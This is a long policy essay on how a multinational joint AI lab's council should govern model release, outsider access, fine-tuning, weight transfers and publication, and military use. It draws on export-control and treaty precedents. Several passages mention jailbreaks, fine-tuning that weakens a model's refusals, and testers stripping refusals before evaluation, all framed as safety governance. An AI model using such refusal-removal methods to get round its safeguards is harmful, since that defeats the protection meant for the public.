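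Some of this is worth keeping secret, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen. De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and classifying the test. American export rules for encryption long took a similar approach, with a public limit on key length and secret methods of assessment. A joint lab could publish its capability thresholds and the council's reasons while keeping the test questions secret.

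De Mooy notes that nobody outside the process knew when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when the period ended. The directive against Fable 5 gave Anthropic no published path to reinstatement. The release plan should name the event that starts a council's review period, however long that period is. The council should have to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as approval, approval with conditions, or refusal with written reasons.

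Too many officials could also intervene. The order gives six offices a role in designing the framework: the Treasury, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already shared its plans for GPT-5.6 with senior officials when Lutnick warned it to get approval from more agencies. Officials had also reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans for Fable 5. If each of the nine founding members had six such offices, management would have to satisfy 54 offices. Each government should instead name one representative whose vote is final, and need new evidence to reopen a decision.

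A rule on release can also widen the gap between what a lab uses and what the public gets. In November, TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relayed an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI had much more advanced systems than they offered the public, and that people inside the companies had discussed using future models only internally. Under the American order, the 30 days of access come before a planned release, so a company that never plans to release a model has no reason to start them. A joint lab can close most of this gap by requiring approval for internal use. Management should also report quarterly which models it is holding back and why. Otherwise, the members' citizens would know little about the most powerful systems they had paid for.

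### What carries over to several governments

Some of the American objections would largely disappear in a joint lab. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting outside access to a private company's model would be a prior restraint, which is a government block on speech before it is published. This objection probably has much less force against a council that votes on its own lab's product, because the council is acting as an owner. The council also wouldn't need to threaten anyone into a "voluntary" process, because the founding treaty would openly give it the power to decide on releases. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process.

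Nine governments are less likely than one president to agree to favour a particular party or company, but they could bargain over places on the list of preview partners. With 100 places, each founding member might expect 11 for its own banks and hospitals, whether or not they were the best choices. The NSA's classified test would also work badly, because eight governments would have to trust a result they couldn't check. Testers from several members should run the tests together and give every member the same results.

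The council also needs a way to respond when someone finds a problem after release. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right. Someone other than the lab would have to do the scoring. The council could then suspend its approval after a high score and let management fix lower-scoring jailbreaks.

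The most serious risk is that the host country bypasses the council. If the United States hosted the joint lab and issued a directive like the one of 12 June, the other members' staff would lose access to their own model, even if all nine governments had approved its release. The founding treaty should therefore exempt the members and their citizens from the host's export controls on the lab's models. A narrow emergency exception may be unavoidable, but it should expire within days unless the council votes to extend it. The host could still ignore the treaty, which is a good reason to spread the computers that run the model across more than one country.

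## Approving access for non-member states, firms and researchers

A release plan covers what the public may do with a model, but some outsiders will want more access. A bank might want help finding flaws in its own software, a task the public version blocks, or a university might want to retrain the model on medical records. Whether such a request needs a vote should depend on who is asking and what the access would let them do.

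### What an outsider can do

An outsider who sends ordinary queries gets the same answers and refusals as everyone else. The lab can also reduce the safeguards for a chosen customer, which gives that customer abilities the lab withholds from the public. In fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the lab trains a private copy of the model on them. The copy stays on the lab's servers, but the training can weaken its refusals even if the customer doesn't intend it. A researcher who inspects a model's internals can read the numbers it computes, which may help explain bad behaviour but also exposes trade secrets. Someone who works inside a secure facility may also see unfinished projects.

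| What the outsider can do | Non-member government | Firm | University researcher | Safety tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send ordinary queries | Approval, once per state | Release plan | Release plan | Release plan |
| Send queries with safeguards reduced | Approval | General authorization for defenders of important software, otherwise approval | Approval | General authorization |
| Fine-tune on the lab's servers | Approval | General authorization | General authorization | General authorization |
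| Inspect the model's internals | Approval | Approval | General authorization | General authorization |
| Work inside a secure facility | Approval | Approval | Approval | General authorization |

"Release plan" means the council's vote on release already covers the access. The last three columns apply to applicants in member states and in non-member states that follow certain rules. Anyone else would need individual approval for anything beyond ordinary queries.

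Non-member governments face the strictest rules because serving a government is a political act, and few will request access. The rules are lightest for safety testers, whose work protects everyone and becomes less useful if delayed. Access for armed forces is a separate decision, even for defensive work such as NATO's use of OpenAI's cyber models (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*).

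### Choosing users one at a time

A lab can choose its users individually, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the company gave selected organisations an early version of Mythos for defensive security work. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

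The White House had opposed a smaller expansion, to about 70 more companies, over concerns about security and a possible shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint. The larger expansion came about a month later, after Anthropic had worked with the government.

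If 70 new companies found flaws as quickly as the first 50 partners, delaying their access by a month would postpone the discovery of about 7,000 serious flaws. The delay would probably do less harm than that number suggests because, according to Anthropic, progress is now limited by how quickly flaws can be checked and fixed.

A council would struggle to approve 200 partners individually, as a company can. At half an hour each, 200 applications would take 100 hours of meetings. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and 200,000 applications would take about 50 years of full-time work. Customers and labs may also resent the process. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, around the time of the restricted GPT-5.6 preview, that OpenAI's chief executive,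 Sam Altman, said he did not like the government picking customers.

### Approving a class, as export licences do

Export control offices handle a similar volume of requests with two kinds of licence. An individual licence typically lets one exporter send particular goods to a named recipient for a stated use. A general licence lets any exporter send a class of goods to certain destinations without asking first, as long as it meets the licence's conditions. The exporter may have to register, and must usually keep records that inspectors can check. The government can bar one exporter from using a general licence, or change or withdraw it for everyone.

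The drafter's main task is to define the class so that people can't easily get around its limits. An American rule on remote access to AI chips, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with the same problem, though it is a licence requirement rather than a general licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, aims to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

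The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 of the example lab's chips, if their speed of 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule counts linked data centres together, applies based on where the customer's ultimate parent is based, and requires a new authorization if a data centre later begins a restricted use. If the data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

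A joint lab needs similar protections, because an applicant could split a large project among three subsidiaries or fine-tune a model on behalf of someone the council had refused. A general authorization might read:

> Management may give firms, universities and safety testers the access that the table assigns to general authorization. Each applicant must be based in a member state or a state in good standing, disclose its owners, funders and purpose, and accept inspection. No applicant may use more than 50,000 chip-hours a year for fine-tuning, counting all organisations under the same control. A user must apply again before changing its purpose. Management must keep records of all use and report new users every quarter. The authorization lasts one year, but the council may withdraw it earlier or exclude a user if it gives written reasons.

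The disadvantage is that management decides who meets the conditions. The council can check those decisions by examining a random sample of files. If management approved 200 applicants in a year and a tenth of them broke the rules, a sample of 20 would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one violator.

A list of approved names is a compromise between the two methods. On 26 June a letter from the US government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, without further licences, to the organisations named in its annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 organisations and that the permission covered their foreign employees. Approving organisations instead of nationalities suits a joint lab, whose staff would come from many countries. But the government reserved the right to change the licence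 requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. That condition is too vague for a user that needs to plan.

### Who counts as being in good standing

The draft treaty in William MacAskill's plan for Forethought sets two conditions for a non-member state to be in good standing. The state must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, and it must not have carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. Few countries could break the training condition, since a run that large would take even the example lab more than nine months. The second condition needs more work because it leaves unclear whether a tariff counts as aggressive action, and it would let a country attack another non-member without losing its standing.

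A state in good standing may buy access to the models the project has opened to outside users, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Good standing is a reasonable basis for allowing ordinary queries, but it doesn't entitle anyone to fine-tune a model or inspect its internals. The project also promises not to use AI to violate these states' sovereignty. That promise should cover every country, because a state that loses access to a product should still be protected from attack.

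Decisions on a state's standing are major decisions and need two-thirds of the votes, but the draft doesn't specify whether a state has standing until the council removes it or lacks it until the council grants it. The United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could block any removal under the first reading and any grant under the second. It would be better to grant standing automatically once inspectors confirm that a state meets published conditions, and to require a vote to remove it. The United States could then protect a friendly state that broke the rules, but management could still suspend dangerous access.

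Intelsat mostly dealt with outsiders by letting them join. Its permanent agreements had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union. Under the interim agreements, newcomers together could hold no more than 17 percent of the votes, so they got service but little control. Intelsat also had rules against price discrimination, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poorer ones benefited too. Forethought counts this among the reasons rich countries stopped supporting the organisation before its privatisation in 2001. A joint lab that promises equal prices should expect some of its largest funders to object eventually.

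CERN often admits scientists from non-member states through universities and institutes that have joined an experiment and share its work and costs. Abecassis and colleagues suggest adapting CERN's approach so that members' access grows with their contribution and research partners can participate more loosely. The link to an institution would be useful to a joint lab because the institution can vouch for its researchers and answer for their mistakes. Tying access to contributions would be a poor rule for safety testers, because their independence matters more than their money.

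### Leverage, equal treatment and outside researchers

Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries controlling frontier AI could threaten to degrade or cut off service to states that depend on it. A joint lab would have the same power over non-members. They expect members with different interests to find it harder than a single state would to withhold AI from everyone, but nine governments might still agree to pressure a small country.

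MacAskill wants some leverage over states, because the benefits of good standing are supposed to discourage them from stealing weights or racing ahead unsafely. Leverage is defensible for that purpose, but not for winning unrelated disputes, such as those over fishing. The council should therefore limit its conditions for access to safety and security, and publish them before anyone applies.

Members will also disagree about each other's companies. Semafor reported that the US was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecoms company. In MacAskill's plan South Korea is a founding member, so its government would expect the company to get the same access as an American one. A member that objects to a company should have to show the council evidence that the company fails a published security standard. Firms from all members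 should get access on the same day and at the same price, or the host's companies could get months ahead of their competitors.

Security standards can also shut out independent researchers. A five-person university group probably can't afford the dedicated security staff that a large bank can. Two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it wanted to prioritise in later expansions. A joint lab could let small groups work remotely on its secured servers, so that their access depends less on their budgets.

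Management has a reason to prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it, so the council's inspectors should choose some of the testers, and management should be able to refuse them only for stated security reasons. Testers should be free to publish their results after removing details that would help an attacker. The state that hosts a secure facility could still deny a tester a visa, which is another reason to offer remote access.

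### Cutting off someone who depends on the model

The American order of 12 June gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, later sued the government, saying the loss of access had significantly hurt its business. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing it had taken the best models away from defenders.

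Governments can act more gradually. The November chip rule gives data centres that already serve the restricted companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). CERN's council said in June 2022 that it intended to end its cooperation agreement with Russia when it expired in November 2024, which gave researchers more than two years to prepare.

The right notice period depends on the reason for the suspension. If a user is attacking hospitals, management should cut off access at once and tell the council afterwards. If a state has missed an inspection deadline, its users should get 90 days to finish their work and retrieve their data. A hostile user could exploit that time, so any access with reduced safeguards should end immediately, while ordinary queries continue for the 90 days.

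Management should need the council's approval to suspend a whole country's access for more than 14 days. Otherwise it could pressure a non-member state in a way that the member governments had agreed not to do themselves. The suspension notice should state what the user must do to regain access and who will decide whether it has done so.

### A university asks to fine-tune a model

Suppose a university in a non-member state wants to fine-tune the example lab's public model to spot dangerous drug combinations in hospital records. The job needs 200 chips for five days, or 24,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

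Management first checks that the state is in good standing. It then looks at who owns and funds the university, whether the work fits the stated purpose, and whether the university has stayed within its yearly limit of 50,000 chip-hours. If the request passes these checks, the lab trains the copy and repeats the safeguard test from its release plan, because the new training may have weakened the model's refusals. The university can query the finished copy but never receives its weights. The council learns about the project in the quarterly report.

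Under the general authorization, the lab could run a job of this size every day on 1 percent of its chips.

Some changes would take the project outside the authorization. The council would have to approve the project individually if a company in a state without good standing were paying for it and would receive the results, or if the university wanted to add data on how mutations help viruses spread, which is a new and much more dangerous purpose. A request for the tuned weights would need a separate vote on transferring them. If the university's state lost its good standing halfway through for a reason unrelated to the university, the researchers could finish within the 90 days and keep their results, but they couldn't start another job.

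## Approving copies, transfers and publication of model weights

A lab can cut off a university's access to a tuned model on the lab's servers within minutes, but nobody can take back the weights once the lab has sent them. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024) notes that someone who has them can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The holder needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights may reveal. The holder can also tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

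Copying model weights is quick. If the example lab's large model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the model is a 2-terabyte file. It would fit on a portable drive, and sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than half an hour.

Moving a copy of the weights to another site, giving a copy to a member government and publishing the weights each need a separate rule, but all three rules depend on how "weights" is defined.

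### What counts as weights

A rule that covered only exact copies of a finished model would be easy to avoid. Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the 2-terabyte file to half a terabyte, often with little loss of ability. Tuning and distillation also produce weights that differ from the original's. An unfinished checkpoint from day 68 of the 90-day training run would save its recipient three-quarters of the computation. Management could also send a model in two halves and argue that the rule covers neither, since neither works alone.

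A definition that closes these gaps might read:

> "Weights" means all or part of the numbers that make up a frontier model, at any stage of training, or any version made from it by tuning, merging, compression or distillation. A version is excluded if it has no dangerous ability beyond those of the best model that anyone can already download. Testers must first try to restore any abilities the lab has removed.

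The exception adapts a US export rule from January 2025. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, that rule did not cover closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A similar exception would let the lab install a small distilled model on a hospital's computers without a vote. The clause refers to dangerous abilities instead of general power because a small model can be mediocre at most things but very good at finding software flaws.

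### Moving weights between sites

RAND sorts security into five levels, according to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
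| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts and offers them as benchmarks, not as a complete standard. The upper levels are hard to reach, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met SL3. The draft treaty in Forethought's plan calls for models that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, which in practice means SL5.

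The council should approve each site that may hold weights, but it can't approve each copy. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 20,000 chips serving users could hold up to 800 copies of it, and engineers would reload some of them every day. The routine exemption could read:

Management may copy weights between approved servers without notifying the council. Both servers must meet the security level the council requires for the model, the weights must stay encrypted in transit, and the lab must log every copy. Management must notify the council before it first moves a model to an approved site in another country. In an emergency, it may notify the council afterwards. Management needs the council's approval to add a site to the approved list.

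The same approval should apply to a contractor's site, such as a rented data centre. RAND treats a small number of monitored, access-controlled systems as a precondition for many other protections, so the council should also ask whether the lab needs another site.

The theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for British, German and Dutch partners, shows why contractors deserve particular care. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, took the designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Dirk Bannink discusses Khan's network in a history of the company. The three governments' strict rules on official transfers couldn't prevent the theft.

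### The Treaty of Almelo

The rules for sharing gas centrifuge technology are still the best precedent for a joint lab's weights. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and its owners had to share the technology among themselves without letting it spread. The treaty in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) creates a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee takes all its decisions unanimously.

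The committee decides on any transfer of the shared information outside the three countries, any licence to use it there, and any export of the equipment. It also approves the sites of major installations. Each partner government may use the information it receives only for the joint work, unless the others agree otherwise.

Urenco was still able to work with outsiders under the unanimity rule. A later UK government text refers to a 1992 agreement with the United States on an enrichment plant there. When the French company Areva wanted to use Urenco's process, the three governments made a new treaty with France, which took effect in 2006, according to a copy held by the Laka Foundation. Both cases needed a separate agreement between governments. Requiring one would be far too slow for ordinary AI services but seems about right for handing a frontier model to another state.

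Two differences suggest that a joint lab should transfer weights less readily than Urenco transferred centrifuge designs. Someone with centrifuge designs still has to build and run a difficult factory, whereas someone with weights can run them on rented chips. The Treaty of Almelo also had three members, and the joint lab's nine will find it harder to agree.

### What a member can claim

A government that has helped pay for a model may expect its own copy, especially after the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned the G7 that month of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A joint lab could answer such fears in five ways:

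| Answer | What a member has if someone cuts it off | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| No national copies | Only the lab's goodwill | Best, because the weights stay at the lab's own sites |
| Guaranteed service | Continued use, if a data centre outside the hostile state's control keeps running | Slightly worse, because the lab needs a second site |
| A copy in escrow | A working copy, once the escrow agent agrees that the lab has broken its promise | Worse, because the agent becomes a target |
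| Encrypted shares | A working copy, if at least five other founding members help | Nearly as good as no copies |
| Full copies | Immediate and independent use, if it has enough chips | Worst, because it adds nine targets and nobody can enforce the safeguards |

Each full copy of the weights gives thieves another site to target. If each site had a 2 percent chance of theft per year (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, a lab with one site would have about a 10 percent chance of a theft within five years. With ten sites, one for the lab and one for each founding member, the chance would be 64 percent. Some governments would guard their copies better than the lab does, but thieves will look for the weakest site. A member with its own copy could also put it to military use without asking the council.

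Full copies are also worth less to their owners than they seem. CAISI, the American testing centre, judged in May 2026 that the downloadable Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and in July that GLM-5.2 was comparable to an American model about six months older. If gaps of that size persist, a government that loses contact with the lab will have a copy better than any downloadable model for perhaps half a year. After that, downloadable models will be about as good, though the government will already be familiar with its copy. The government would also need a data centre to run the model for a whole country.

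Guaranteed service gives most members more of what they want. Abecassis and colleagues list guaranteed access among the main benefits of a joint project. Almelo required the joint companies to try to meet every enrichment order from customers in a member country, and to meet it if that country covered whatever part of the extra cost the companies and the other members wouldn't pay. The example lab could reserve 2,000 chips for each founding member, or 18,000 in total, which would just fit beside a training run on 80,000 chips. The lab's treaty should forbid management or the host from suspending a member's service without a council vote.

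Tiers based on financial contribution are reasonable for chip time but make little sense for weights, because a large contribution doesn't make a copy any harder to steal. Some members will still say that those who pay more should get more. Belfield describes how the F-35 fighter programme sorted America's allies into three tiers, which reflected their financial contribution, how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft.

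Escrow depends heavily on the agent, which has to judge whether the lab has broken its promise. The lab and the member will disagree about that when the member most needs the service. The agent also has to obey the courts of the country where it is based. Splitting a key among the members avoids relying on any single agent, so it is the better backup for guaranteed service.

### How to split a key

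The lab can guard against the host in the way MacAskill suggests without splitting the enormous file of weights. It can encrypt the file with a key, which is a large random number, give every founding member the encrypted file, and split the key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. It is easiest to see with three members, any two of whom should be able to recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

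*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

The first member gets the height of the line at 1, which is 10. The second gets the height at 2, which is 13, and the third gets the height at 3, which is 16. Any two of these points determine the line, so two members together can work out its height at zero, which is 7. A member with only one point learns nothing about that number, because lines through that point can have any height at zero.

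To require six members out of nine, the lab uses a curve with five random coefficients instead of one:

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The steps are:

1. The lab encrypts the weights with the random key *K*.
2. It picks the five coefficients at random.
3. It gives the first member *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9).
4. It destroys the key, the coefficients and any unencrypted backups.
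5. To open the file, six members combine their numbers, work out the only curve of this kind that passes through all six points, and read off its height at zero.

Any of the 84 possible groups of six can rebuild the key. Five members learn nothing, because for every possible key there is exactly one such curve through their five points. If four members refuse, only five are left and the file stays shut. (In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, like hours on a clock, so the size of a share gives no hint of the key.)

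Rebuilding the key depends only on how many members take part, while council decisions in MacAskill's plan also depend on voting shares. The United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could block any council decision to open the backup, but six of its eight partners could still rebuild the key without it. Giving the United States a separate piece of the key that every opening requires would defeat the backup's purpose, because the country most able to seize the lab could then also lock everyone else out of the backup. It is better to accept that six allies could misuse the backup and to specify in writing when they may open it, for example after the host has blocked the lab's service for 30 days.

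The larger problem is that the lab ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which leaves them in the memory of thousands of chips. It can't ask six governments for their shares of the key every time a server restarts, so the key has to stay in the data centre too. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, which makes copying harder, but whoever seizes the building also has the chips. Splitting the key therefore protects stored copies and retired models but does very little for a model in use.

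### Members that leave and states that host

The Treaty of Almelo allows a government to withdraw after ten years on one year's notice. The UK government's text of the treaty requires prompt negotiations about the consequences, and the government's duties on secrecy and non-proliferation continue after it leaves. No government seems to have used the clause. The Dutch treaty database entry, Verdragenbank's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, lists all three original parties and no terminations. Ten years is too long for a lab whose chips may lose most of their value in four, so it might be reasonable to let a government give one year's notice after four years.

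If the departing state has only guaranteed service, the lab can end the guarantee when the notice period expires and treat the state like any other customer. If the state has a full copy of the weights, it can promise to delete it, but no inspector can prove that another copy doesn't exist. That is a strong reason not to give members copies, because a member could threaten to leave with one whenever it lost a vote.

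A departing member also keeps its share of the key. One share is harmless alone, but the lab should re-encrypt the weights with a new key, split that key among the remaining eight members, and have every member destroy the old file. Two-thirds of eight, rounded up, is still six members, so three refusals would now be enough to block.

Know-how is harder to recover than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. It recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A joint lab can do this for its most sensitive methods, though researchers from nine countries may dislike the restriction. Staff should still have a duty of secrecy after their country leaves the lab, but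 they will take some of the knowledge with them.

A state that hosts a data centre physically controls it, regardless of the treaty's terms. MacAskill's plan puts half the computing power in the United States. The plan's kill switches could stop a model that the host had seized, but not copies the host had already made. The plan does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, any member could shut down everyone's service during a dispute.

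RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil. The council should therefore vote on where the data centres go, as Almelo's committee did for its installations. The host country should not get a copy of the weights, or any extra right to inspect them, in return for the land and electricity. A second data centre in another country would keep the service running if the first host turned hostile. In the earlier calculation, adding it raises the five-year chance of theft from 10 to 18 percent, which is a substantial increase but much smaller than the increase from nine national copies.

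### American export rules

If the host is the United States, moving weights to that second data centre is an export. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes how the Commerce Department told its staff that May not to enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect.

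WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The other changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern chips and data centres, so there appears to be no general licence requirement left for model weights.

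But the government can still act against a single developer. June's export-control directive to Anthropic relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat a model itself as a controlled item, and access to it as an export. A joint lab in the United States can't plan around orders like that. Its treaty should state that transfers between approved sites in member countries need no export licence. The lab should also have the second site running before it trains any model that the host might want to keep.

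Any broader American licensing of weights could also be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that a licensing system should include protections for speech anyway. As with release, this matters less for a council that decides about its own lab's model.

### Publishing weights

Publishing the weights would end the fear of being cut off, for members and everyone else, and let any university study the model without asking permission. There is clearly demand for downloadable models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, many of them downloadable, handled about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that routes queries to different models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than a billion downloads and were the basis for about 40 percent of new derivative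 models on Hugging Face. If democracies want the world's software to be built on models they helped design, keeping all their own models closed will make that harder.

Safety is the main argument against publishing model weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) stresses that developers lose control once they publish, and that export rules can help only at certain chokepoints. After the jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter and put it on its own servers. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, it could have done nothing about the copies already in use. A licence can forbid some uses, as Meta's does for most military uses, but criminals will ignore it.

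Abecassis and colleagues expected in 2025 that security agencies would press developers to stop publishing once downloadable models became dangerous enough. In the United States, something like this happened first to closed models. Chinese developers kept publishing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and the company promised to publish its weights within two weeks. The result suggests that the gap may be shorter than six months for some skills, although a leaderboard is weaker evidence than CAISI's tests.

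The evidence supports publishing some models late and others never. If downloadable models already have all of a new model's dangerous abilities, publishing it adds little risk and brings most of the benefits. A lab at the frontier might reach that point six to eight months after finishing a model, and a lab that is well behind could publish almost at once. That may suit Europe's EFAI, whose founders haven't yet settled their terms for publication. The new model has to be compared with downloadable ones separately for each dangerous ability, because CAISI's figures are for models as a whole, and the gap in hacking or biology could be longer.

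Testers should assume that someone will try to improve the model after downloading it. Before measuring its most dangerous skills, they could use 1 percent of the original training computation to remove its refusals and improve those skills. For the 90-day run, that is about 1.7 million chip-hours, or $3.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a rich criminal group could afford. Better tools will still make some published models more dangerous than any test predicted, so the council should leave a safety margin.

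Every publication of a model that meets the definition of weights should need a vote. A stricter majority is easier to justify here than for any other decision on the list, because a council that wrongly refuses can approve the same model three months later. MacAskill's rule for major decisions could require eight founding members to agree instead of six, so that any two of them could block a publication. The United States could still block one alone, because it holds 52 percent of the votes and approval requires two-thirds, but no other founding member could do so to win a trade concession.

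## Approving military uses

A government can use a model for military purposes without having its own copy of the weights, because its armed forces can query the lab's servers like any other customer. Every founding member in MacAskill's plan has armed forces, yet his nine major decisions include nothing on military use. His project would promise to respect the sovereignty of states in good standing, but that promise doesn't settle what each member's own armed forces may do with the model. Older joint projects usually addressed military use in a sentence or two of their treaties.

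### What older treaties allow

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) has the strictest wording. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Publication makes weapons work hard to hide, but it also lets armies use the results, since the clause limits only the work CERN does. A joint AI lab can't publish everything it makes, so it would need inspectors to check for weapons work, as readers of CERN's publications can.

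The agreement for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, covers more people. Its members include China, Russia and the United States. The text on EUR-Lex requires both the organization and its members to use any technology they get from the project "solely for peaceful purposes" and forbids them to pass it to anyone else for other purposes. Members may still use whatever they developed independently. That exception would be hard to apply to AI, because a researcher who spends three years at the lab and then joins a defence ministry brings a mixture of the lab's ideas and her own.

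Enforcement at ITER is weak. If consultation fails, a member can ask for mediation, which must start within 30 days and finish within another 60. After that, a dispute goes to arbitration or another procedure only if the parties agree, so a member that has broken the rule can avoid a binding decision.

The Space Station agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces, also limits the station to peaceful purposes. But the partner that provides a part of the station, such as a laboratory module, decides whether a planned use of that part is peaceful. The partners therefore never had to agree on what "peaceful" means, and they can apply different standards to the parts they provide. A partner can't use this power to keep the others from shared resources such as electricity.

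The nearest thing an AI model has to a module is a data centre. If each host government decided which uses of its own chips were peaceful, the US government would decide for half the lab under MacAskill's plan.

### Two readings of "peaceful"

The convention of the European Space Agency (ESA) commits it to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes". In *Europe in Space*, Parsonson quotes the space lawyer Sarah Madden, who explains that "peaceful" can mean either non-military or not aggressive or hostile. The second reading allows defensive military work.

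ESA told Parsonson that it and its members have consistently used the second reading. But Madden says ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years and has treated them as permissible for at least the last 20 years.

The biggest step came in November 2025, when ministers approved a record €22.3 billion for ESA. Of that, €1.35 billion, or about 6 percent, will pay for the agency's first initiative to support its members' space defence programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025). ESA called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change and signed a letter of intent with Poland to study a new centre for security and dual-use work (ESA, 2025). In January 2026 it named the head of a new directorate whose tasks include defence. ESA's summary of its October 2026 council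 meeting lists no further decision on defence, and the ministerial meeting planned for 15 December was to focus on exploration (ESA, 2026).

ESA didn't need to amend its convention for any of this. If a lab's treaty says "peaceful", the word will probably mean whatever most members want in 20 years. If the members want to rule out all military work, CERN's wording is safer, because an air defence system is plainly a military requirement even if it never attacks anyone.

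ESA treats objecting members fairly well. Its defence work is an optional programme, so governments can decline to pay for it (ESA, 2025). Those that decline may still be affected. Members pledged about €167 million for one part of the programme, which needed €100 million, but only a little over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, for which ESA had projected €3.7 billion.

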